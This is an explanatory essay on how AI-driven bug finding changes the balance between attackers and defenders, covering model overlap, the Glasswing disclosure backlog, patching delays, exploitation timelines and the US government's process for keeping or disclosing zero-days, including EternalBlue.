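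The pattern also assumes that both sides increase their effort together. If AI takes over attackers' skilled labour, organisations that are slow to modernise, the subject of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), may not keep up. In the 100-flaw program, if the defender still finds 10 flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10 to finding 50, the attacker's zero-days rise from 9 to 45.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treated a better search tool as an increase in effort by both sides, and called its short-term effect ambiguous. More searching would help attackers at first, but automatic tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe had no data on which effect was larger. The basic pattern remained when they relaxed their assumptions to allow overlapping finds or diminishing returns.

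### When both sides run similar AI models

Anderson's argument depends on the idea that "different testers find different bugs", which was a reasonable assumption about human testers. The security company HackerOne worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard to model the market for zero-days. In the model, attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature software, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, so buying flaws one at a time rarely takes one away from an attacker. Although HackerOne sells bug bounties, its *The Wolves of Vuln Street* therefore concluded that paying for better search tools would drain attackers' stockpiles more efficiently.

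If an attacker and a defender run the same AI model on the same code, they may well find many of the same flaws. In the extreme case, the defender runs the model until it finds nothing more and fixes everything it found. An attacker with that model would then find nothing usable, even if thousands of flaws remained that the model couldn't detect. The defender then has to find only the flaws the attacker can find, which is still a great deal of work but can be finished.

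The Linux kernel's security team has seen this overlap in practice. The kernel's documentation now tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report such bugs at once, often on the same day. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", Slashdot reported. According to Tom's Hardware, the team used to receive two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day.

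The bugs that coding agents find also overlap more with each other than with the bugs people find. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, then had AI agents search the original code. The best agent found only 20.8 percent of them, though most of the agents' other finds were also real bugs. Within the same type of bug, separate runs of one small OpenAI model overlapped with each other about 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Most of these bugs were not security flaws, but if the same pattern holds for security flaws, a defender who relies on human reviewers could miss the ones an attacker's model finds.

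But the overlap is far from complete. In Simecek and colleagues' test, a single run found on average 68 percent of the flaws that the same model found in four runs, so a defender who stops after one run leaves flaws that an attacker can find by running the model again. Different models also missed partly different flaws. Twelve runs across three cheap models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, while four runs of the best single model found 65 for $128.

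A large gap between the two sides' models matters more. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave other models the files that contained six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Simecek and colleagues' cheap models found up to 65 of 95 flaws, but those 95 included many easier ones in web software. Six flaws are too few to give a rate, but the two results together suggest that cheap models can reproduce many of the easy finds and few of the hardest. If so, a defender with the stronger model can remove most of the flaws that attackers can find, while an attacker with the stronger model will find flaws that the defender missed.

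OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* lists 14 CVEs from the company's search tool, two of them with dual reporting. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, OpenAI says the tool independently found vulnerable code matching four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small networking program. Both samples are small, and their overlaps differ too much to give a general rate. All of this evidence also comes from people who report what they find. A hospital's safety depends on how often criminals find the same flaws with the same models, which is unknown.

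Even a high overlap wouldn't protect a defender from a persistent attacker if the remaining misses were random. If each flaw the attacker found had a 90 percent chance of already being fixed, an attacker who found ten would still have a 65 percent chance of having at least one that worked. The defender is much better protected if both models miss the same flaws, but only until somebody builds a better model.

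### Searching first

It matters who searches first mainly because attackers and defenders can find the same flaws. Suppose the volunteer runs a model on the scanning library in March and a criminal runs the same model in June. If they find the same flaw, the volunteer has had three months to fix it and get the fix to the hospitals. If the criminal searches first, he has those three months to attack the hospitals before the volunteer finds the flaw.

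Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin where researchers win prizes by demonstrating attacks on popular software, offers a rare example of this effect. OpenAI says that it found a flaw in Firefox during a safety test of GPT-5.5 and that Mozilla fixed it two days before the contest. It also says the fix led five of the six registered Firefox teams to withdraw. Nobody broke into Firefox at the event. If OpenAI is right about why the teams withdrew, several of them were relying on the same flaw and had no replacement ready, which is hard to reconcile with Anderson's picture of a million bugs found at random. This is a single case, and OpenAI chose to publicise it.

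The advantage can also be very short. When several people find a flaw on the same day, a defender has no lead unless they started searching before the model was widely available.

Defenders have traditionally had another advantage in source code, which Brian had and Paddy didn't, but AI weakens that advantage. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had seven models search 12 parts of Windows without the source code. The best model found 116 distinct bugs, the next best found 56, and the three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) found between 13 and 19 each. Finding the best model's first 51 bugs cost about $1,500. Torvalds argued in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* that AI can help outsiders find flaws in closed software but can't help them fix those flaws, which only the maker can do. Attackers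 can read all the code in open-source software, but so can anyone who wants to help repair it.

The maker's clearest advantage comes before release, when nobody outside can search the product. A flaw removed then never reaches customers such as hospitals, so there is no race to find it. Open-source code is visible as soon as a developer adds it, but a quick search can still catch a flaw before most users receive it. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and developers fixed three of them within days of the code being written. During one 30-day period, OpenAI's tool scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and flagged 792 critical flaws and 10,561 serious ones, according to Cyber Security News (2026). These are the tool's own classifications, so some may be false alarms.

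### New flaws in new code

Anderson's example and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model both assume a fixed number of flaws, but developers keep adding code. Shi and colleagues found that although OpenBSD and Firefox became safer overall, the flaws in newly added code rose and fell without steady improvement. Both projects became safer because people kept removing old flaws.

AI increases the amount of new code, and Paina and colleagues cite research that coding agents already produce it faster than people can review it. In Ozment and Schechter's study, people reported about 6.6 flaws for every million lines of OpenBSD code. If AI wrote code as safely as those careful developers, 10 million extra lines would still add about 66 flaws, and defenders would have to remove that many more to keep the total from rising. Checking each change as it is written could catch many of these flaws, since the model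 that writes the code can also check it.

Old software is harder to protect. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Schneier on Security, describes an optimistic outcome in which AI agents continuously scan all software on a network and patch each flaw they find. But if defenders can find flaws in legacy software and can't reliably patch them, the essay predicts that attackers will concentrate there. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner whose maker has gone out of business could find a flaw before attackers do and still have no way to fix it.

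## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

When someone finds a flaw in the volunteer's scanning library, the 200 hospitals that run it are still exposed. The volunteer has to check the report and write a patch, and then each hospital has to test and install it. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than these later steps. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's effort to secure important software, models now find flaws faster than people can check, report and patch them.

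### Checking the report

The volunteer has to reproduce the fault, work out whether an outsider could reach it, and check that nobody has already reported it. A mistaken report can take as long to check as a correct one. In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, spent hours on five findings that Anthropic's Mythos model had labelled "confirmed". Only one was a vulnerability, and it was minor, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). By November, curl had rejected 19 of 34 later reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and still had nine to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

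Severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to read first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. curl was receiving so many that, since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts. This saves the maintainers work, but it lets attackers read those reports before there is a fix.

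### The Glasswing backlog

Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, also has an open-source side that outsiders can follow. Anthropic runs its models on free software, pays security firms to check some of the results, and reports flaws to the maintainers. On 22 May 2026 it gave these figures:

- Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
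- Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws, and 1,094 to be both real and of high or critical severity.
- Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some of the 530 had gone out unchecked, because the maintainers had asked for everything.

Anthropic also publishes running totals for all severities. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the totals on 2 November.

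| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November. The number without a known patch still tripled, because reports arrived faster than patches. Some of the 4,458 may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November total to maintainers without an outside check and warns that these may include false alarms.

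VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, published a much bleaker count a week later. Its researcher Patrick Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 217 findings were marked "fixed", 4,866 more had gone to maintainers and 193 had not yet been reported. Only 15 findings had been marked "fixed" since September, and he concluded that repairs had stalled.

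The two counts of fixes differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick found that the 217 are those of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger. If so, about 412 of the 4,866 flaws that look unrepaired already have a patch. Anthropic's total rose from 421 in September to 629 in November, so repairs had not stalled. But Garrity had pointed out the mismatch in September, and two months later the ledger and dashboard still didn't match. Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before the article was published.

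In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some maintainers had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic's reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. By November, the 90 days had passed for the flaws reported in May. The 90-day period may still explain why many others were unpatched, since more than half of the reported flaws were added to the ledger after early September.

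Many findings have also not yet reached a maintainer. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says it also has confirmed flaws that it lacks the staff to report. In October it launched a scanner that maintainers can ask to have run on their projects. Maintainers check the results themselves, which shortens Anthropic's queue.

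Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not support with details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. In its ledger, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders check later that nobody has altered the description. But outsiders can't yet tell from the ledger how many of the unpatched findings are serious.

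More people could be paid to write repairs. Companies that used Anthropic's tools on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. A project at the software company Red Hat had repaired 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

### Writing a patch that breaks nothing

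The volunteer might add the missing length check in an hour. But some old scanners may have been writing wrong lengths into harmless files for years, and a strict check would make the library reject those files. The volunteer has to discover this before hospitals install the fix. Anthropic reports that high or critical flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average.

Widely used software is harder to change safely because more programs depend on how it already behaves. PHP, a programming language, runs roughly 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server. Follow-up work to a 2024 security audit had revealed early signs of the problem behind one of them, according to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026).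 The repair had to keep existing websites running and work with other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, acknowledged that a lack of resources and weaknesses in its own decision-making had also contributed to the delay.

### A patch shows attackers where the flaw was

An attacker can find the missing check by comparing the old and new versions of the scanning library, but turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take skilled people days or weeks. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites a test in which Mythos produced eight exploits from flaws that were already public, within hours and for well under $20,000.

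A patch can also point to flaws that it doesn't fix. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a programmer who forgot one length check may have forgotten others. They expect AI to help attackers find several similar flaws in the same program, so that an attack still works after a patch fixes one of them.

Sometimes public code reveals a flaw before users can install a fix. Developers often correct the version they are working on first and copy the correction into released versions later. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses a search for cases where nobody had copied the correction. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find, which helps attackers as well as the researchers who report them.

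Software makers can delay publishing an explanation of the flaw, but they can't give users the patch without also giving it to attackers. Attackers can then study the patch to find the flaw and try to exploit it before users install the fix.

### Testing and installing

Hospital technicians have good reasons not to install a patch within the hour. If the records system fails to start afterwards, doctors can't see which drugs their patients take. A criminal whose exploit fails usually loses only a few seconds of computing time.

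Some invented figures show how a hospital might weigh this. An untested patch has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, so installing it at once costs $5,000 on average. Two weeks of testing reduce the chance to 0.1 percent and the average cost to $500, a saving of $4,500. But the hospital stays exposed for those two weeks. If a break-in would cost $5 million, testing first is worthwhile only when the chance of a break-in through this flaw during the two weeks is below

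4,500 / 5,000,000 = 0.09%

or about 1 in 1,100. For most flaws the chance is probably lower than that, because attackers never use most flaws. For a flaw that criminals are already using against hospitals, it could be far higher, and the hospital should install the patch at once or disconnect the system. A single waiting period for every patch would be too slow for the dangerous few and might be needlessly risky for the rest.

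Most organisations take much longer than two weeks. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Organisations do seem to prioritise the flaws under attack, but they patch them only about three weeks sooner. The data comes from February 2026, before AI searches sharply increased the number of patches.

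An organisation also has to find every copy of the flawed software it runs. In March 2017, Equifax, an American company that keeps people's credit records, received a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. Its staff finished patching within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. Equifax had relied on employees to know which software ran where, although an audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory.

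### How soon attackers arrive

Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, estimates that in 2025 attackers began to exploit flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

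The average can be negative because the count starts at zero on the day of the patch. A first attack ten days later counts as 10, and a first attack ten days earlier counts as −10. Imagine five flaws, four of them first attacked 10 days after the patch and one attacked 75 days before it:

(10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 75) / 5 = −7

The average is −7 days even though attackers used four of the five flaws only after a patch existed. Kutscher takes Mandiant's figure to mean that attacks routinely begin before the patch. That may be true, but a few very early attacks could produce the same average. The figure also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use.

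Quick patching still helps when the first attack comes before the patch, because later attackers often use the same flaw. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, before the patches were out. Three more groups began afterwards, when a patch could have stopped them.

Other measurements start from the day a flaw becomes public. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws that the security company tracked across its customers' and users' servers. Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) examines 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

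| Measured by | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch released | First exploitation | Average of −7 days in 2025 |
| CrowdSec | Flaw published | First attack seen on its network | 36% within a day, 85% within 30 days |
| Heaton | Flaw published | Exploitation confirmed in CISA's catalogue | 30.5% within 30 days, median of 272 days |

CrowdSec's figures are better evidence of how fast attackers move, because CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack, so Heaton's median of 272 days is probably much too long. However, CrowdSec can detect only attacks its software recognises, and it sells protection against them. Healey writes that the gap between disclosure and exploitation has shrunk to three hours. Three hours can't be the typical gap if CrowdSec is right that 64 percent of exploited flaws went more than a day without an attack.

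Even so, 30 days is far less than the 87 days organisations typically take to patch an exploited flaw. Many organisations are still exposed when attacks begin, even if the software's maker released a patch the day the flaw became public.

Patching also can help prevent only some break-ins. Exploits were the most common way in for intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32 percent. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, accounted for another 11 percent.

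### Who is left exposed

Murphy and Stone call organisations "trailing-edge" if they depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. They contrast these with "leading-edge" companies such as Google, which can search their own software for flaws and change it quickly. A UK government survey suggests that many British businesses are trailing-edge. Only 32 percent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password), and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

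This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable companies have always far outnumbered skilled attackers, so most companies with poor security escaped attention. If an attack costs $20,000 in skilled labour and has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $100,000, the criminal loses $10,000 on average and picks another target. If AI cuts that cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $9,000, even though the company's security has not changed. Murphy and Stone therefore expect AI to bring many more attacks on organisations that were not worth attacking before. Moody's likewise warns that small and mid-sized companies could become profitable targets.

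One objection is that criminals hold back because they fear provoking governments, and would continue to. Murphy and Stone reply that cheap attacks would bring in more criminals, who would find it harder to restrain one another, and that AI could hide the clues investigators use to identify them. In 2025, when they made this forecast, most successful break-ins that Mandiant investigated still came from ordinary human and organisational failures, and Kutscher did not regard AI as the direct cause.

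Organisations may also spend too little because other people bear much of the loss. A company whose customer records leak rarely has to compensate every customer for the harm. Software makers can also escape much of the loss their flaws cause. In January 2003, SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself), got into machines through a flaw in Microsoft software. Healey was on the security team of an investment bank that cut itself off from the internet for a week and lost millions of dollars. The bank bore that cost, though only Microsoft could have written safer code. Pressure from customers and governments over such worms eventually led Microsoft to stop work on new Windows features for two months and retrain 8,500 employees.

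Some equipment can't be patched because the maker has closed, has ended support or never built in a way to update it. Healey expects AI defences to reach mainly wealthy, well-run organisations and the customers of big technology platforms. He lists medical devices, old hospital hardware, industrial controls, satellites and home routers among the things these defences will probably miss. A hospital can move an old scanner to a separate network, or put a filter in front of it that blocks known attacks. CrowdSec calls such a filter a virtual patch, and had one running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. But a filter leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker may find a way around the filter.

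A patch installed after a break-in may also leave the intruder inside. Mandiant found spies hiding on routers and other network equipment, which usually can't run standard security software. In some cases they stayed for nearly 400 days, and their tools survived restarts and ordinary clean-up.

### Whether worms will return

Healey argues that AI will bring back the conditions of the early 2000s, when many computers shared the same unpatched flaws. The SQL Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in about ten minutes. Healey cites an estimate that worms caused over $250 billion (in 2025 dollars) of losses between 1999 and 2004. Afterwards Microsoft's software improved, companies added more layers of defence, and spies and professional criminals came to rely more on deceiving their victims. Healey expects AI to expose tens of thousands of flaws faster than defenders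 can patch them, which would again favour attackers who care little whom they hit. He compares this period to a forest fire because it would clear away old software and make room for safer systems.

A worm can spread widely through a flaw that has already been patched if many users are late to install the patch. In 2017, WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier, hit hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion, according to Murphy and Stone.

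Exploitation figures so far show no comparable surge. VulnCheck estimates that attackers still use about 1.4 percent of published flaws. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws would have risen in line with the number published, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026 up to mid-November. But in August, Garrity told Bressers (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing year over year, which would mean that the share was falling. The two statements cover different periods and aren't fully consistent, but neither suggests that attackers are using a larger share of flaws. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have used two.

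A steady share is weak evidence against Healey, however, because it measures how many flaws are exploited, not how many victims each one claims. The SQL Slammer worm spread through a single flaw. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small number of flaws with a large impact. Thousands of new flaws in obscure programs would lower the share without making a worm any less likely.

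PHP2Shell was a more direct test, since PHP runs on so many websites and an attacker needed no password. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and that "mass activity" followed soon after the release. By 25 October, 1,187 internet addresses had attacked servers on CrowdSec's network, but the number of new attackers had levelled off at about 130 a day. According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), these were attempts, and the company had not seen mass exploitation. No public exploit yet worked reliably against PHP's default settings, so website owners had at least a few more days to install the patch, but only until somebody published a better exploit.

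## Why intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret

A software maker can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported. An intelligence agency that finds one may keep it secret because the people it spies on use the same software.

### The case for secrecy

Suppose a hostile country's foreign ministry opens its scanned documents with the same library the 200 hospitals use. The NSA finds the missing length check and uses it to read the ministry's files. If the NSA tells the volunteer about the flaw, the hospitals and the ministry will both get the patch, and the NSA will have to find another way in.

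Officials who defend keeping flaws secret argue that they can't get some intelligence any other way. Rob Joyce ran the NSA's hacking unit before he became White House cybersecurity coordinator. In 2017 he wrote of using secret flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). His predecessor, Michael Daniel, argued in 2014 that an agency might use a secret flaw to stop a terrorist attack, or to discover worse flaws that foreign hackers were already using.

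They also point out that rivals won't report the flaws they find in return, and that China even makes software companies report flaws to its government. If the United States reported everything it found, it would lose its ways into foreign systems while its rivals kept theirs. But this applies only to flaws the rivals haven't found. If a rival already knows about the one in the scanning library, reporting it would stop both sides from using it.

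Another argument for keeping a flaw secret is that reporting it would do the hospitals little good if the library contains hundreds more, because a criminal who loses one can find another. Ablon and Bogart (2017) make this argument in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. But if flaws are that plentiful, the NSA could also replace the one it reported, so it would lose little too.

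The main drawback of secrecy is that the hospitals stay exposed for as long as the ministry does. The Allies did not face this conflict when they broke Germany's Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War, because the two sides used different machines. Today people all over the world run the same programs. Trey Herr, who studied the problem at Harvard, told CyberScoop that if other people often find the same flaws, the government should keep fewer of them or examine each decision more strictly.

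### Flaws that "nobody but us" can use

The NSA uses the label NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for flaws that it thinks it can safely leave open. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but takes "four acres of Cray computers" to exploit. If only the United States has that much computing power, no criminal or foreign spy can use the flaw against Americans. The flaw in the scanning library would not qualify, because anyone who can prepare a damaged file could use it.

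To label a flaw NOBUS ("nobody but us") correctly, the NSA has to know what foreign agencies can do, which those agencies hide. The label also has to stay correct for as long as the NSA keeps the flaw secret. An attack that needs four acres of computers today may need only a roomful in ten years, and a leaked NSA memo from 2012 already warned that other countries were catching up. The label is even harder to justify for flaws the agency buys, because anyone with enough money could have bought them, and the seller may have sold them to someone else too.

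Even if an agency is right that others lack the skill to find a flaw, they could still steal the means to exploit it. Finding the flaw may take brilliant mathematicians, but once they have turned it into a simple program, anyone who steals the program can use it.

### How the government decides

US officials developed the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2008 and 2009, and for years they did not discuss it in public. The effort to make the government acknowledge it began in April 2014, according to the Century Foundation, a think tank. Bloomberg had alleged that the NSA knew about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, and had kept it secret. The government denied this, and Daniel then described some of the questions he asked before agreeing to keep a flaw secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a redacted copy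 of the VEP rules in 2016.

The White House finally published a charter in November 2017. By then the government had lost control of secret hacking tools, and others had used them in large attacks, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

Under the charter, an agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret. The secretariat passes the report to the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to object. If the agencies can't settle a dispute within another seven business days, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if its members can't agree. After a decision to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

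The board's members come from these departments and agencies:

- the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce
- the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA)
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Office of Management and Budget

The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense, and the FBI through the Department of Justice. Homeland Security, the parent department of CISA, is probably the most likely to defend a hospital's interests. The health department has no permanent seat, though other agencies can join when a flaw concerns them. The volunteer who wrote the library has no say and doesn't know the discussion is happening.

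The board is supposed to favour disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding need to use the flaw. Its members consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these against the value of the intelligence and whether the agency could get it another way. They also consider the harm to American companies and to relations with allies if the secret came out. The charter gives no formula for combining these factors, so two boards could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

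Some flaws escape this review because a contract or an agreement with a foreign partner forbids the government from disclosing them. The FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for the method it used to unlock an iPhone in 2016. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, argued that the bureau should have submitted the method to the VEP, but the FBI said the contractor's rights prevented this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DefCon US Government Only Holds Dozens of Zero-Days*. The exemption may make sellers more willing to deal with the government, but it also gives an agency that wants to avoid review a reason to buy on terms that forbid disclosure.

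### How many flaws the government keeps

The best-known outside estimate of how many zero-days the U.S. government holds comes from *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016). Healey thought, with "moderate confidence", that the government held dozens and was probably adding fewer than ten a year. He found it hard to arrive at a total much above 50 or 60, while many experts had guessed hundreds or thousands.

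Part of his evidence was a budget of $25.1 million for secret purchases of flaws. That would buy about 250 flaws at $100,000 each, but 12 at $1 million and five at $2 million would use up $22 million of it. The budget could therefore have bought very different numbers of flaws, and it doesn't cover those the agencies found themselves.

The total also depends on how long each flaw lasts. Ablon and Bogart later estimated that a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average before somebody else finds and publishes it. An agency that kept nine a year would accumulate about 9 × 6.9 = 62, close to Healey's upper figure. But Healey believed the government had kept dozens a year before 2014. At 24 a year, the same calculation gives about 166. His estimate may therefore be too low, unless the agencies reported or used up many of the older flaws.

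In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The intelligence agencies don't record whether makers patch the disclosed flaws, so the report can't show how many of the 39 disclosures led to a fix. Zetter points out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that these were the first such figures the government had released, and that it still keeps the number of retained flaws secret.

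In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it reviewed. At that rate, the government would have kept about three of the 29 new cases in 2023 secret. This would fit Healey's estimate, but the calculation applies one agency's old percentage to the whole government. Even a few secret flaws can do great damage if one is in Windows.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It could take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. Former employees later said the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. They also said some staff had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

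In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. The first batch contained 15 exploits, several of which used apparent zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that American companies relied on to keep intruders out. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, took the leak as proof that officials had been wrong to deny having a stockpile. Healey thought the process needed strengthening but found too little evidence to call it hopelessly broken. He thought the best defence of keeping the Cisco flaw secret was that the NSA might have been watching for signs that others had found it, ready to warn the company.

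The NSA warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw after learning that somebody had stolen EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so anyone could use it.

The WannaCry worm began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It locked files for ransom and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, whose users could have installed the March patch. Users of Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, got a free patch only after the attack began.

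NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it then spread through companies' networks using stolen passwords and two leaked NSA exploits, one of which was EternalBlue. It could take passwords from one unpatched machine and use them to get into many patched ones, so putting Microsoft's patch on most of a company's computers was not enough. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

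The case shows that the NSA could lose control of a flaw it had kept secret, and that attackers could then use the agency's own work to harm hospitals. The attackers used a stolen exploit, so the case is not evidence that other people often find the same flaws. Not every victim was helpless, because the NSA's late warning gave Microsoft time to release a patch before the exploit became public, but many organisations failed to install it.

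The NSA still bears some responsibility, even though a patch existed. If it had reported the flaw five years earlier, people would have had years to update or replace their computers, and far fewer would have been vulnerable in 2017. Attackers might have studied the earlier patch and built their own worm, but they would have had to do the work themselves. So secrecy very probably made the damage worse. Whether it was still worthwhile depends on what the NSA learned with EternalBlue, which the public can't judge.

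Other secret collections have leaked. WikiLeaks published what it said were CIA hacking techniques, and a 2015 break-in at Hacking Team, a company that sold spying software, exposed at least three zero-days. Marshall Erwin, then at Mozilla, told The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* that the earlier debate had focused on whether someone else might discover a flaw independently. An agency also has to consider how likely its collection is to be stolen, and one theft can expose dozens of flaws.

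### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already holds. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of BUSBY, their pseudonym for a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits. They believed its collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records of the flaws people report to them.

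| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 207 exploits from one group, 2002–2016 | 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw to its maker |
| Main result | 5.76% a year | 12.7% overall |
| Range | 0.87% in 90 days, about 40% in 14 years | 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |

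Ablon and Bogart imagined a group that checks its stock of exploits once a year and throws out every one whose flaw has become public. They calculated that the group would discard a median of 5.76 percent of its stock each year, though the share varied widely from year to year.

Herr and colleagues instead counted how many flaws had at least two separate finders. A flaw in Chrome counted if Google's own testers and an outside researcher both found it, but not if one person reported it twice. They included only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity ones.

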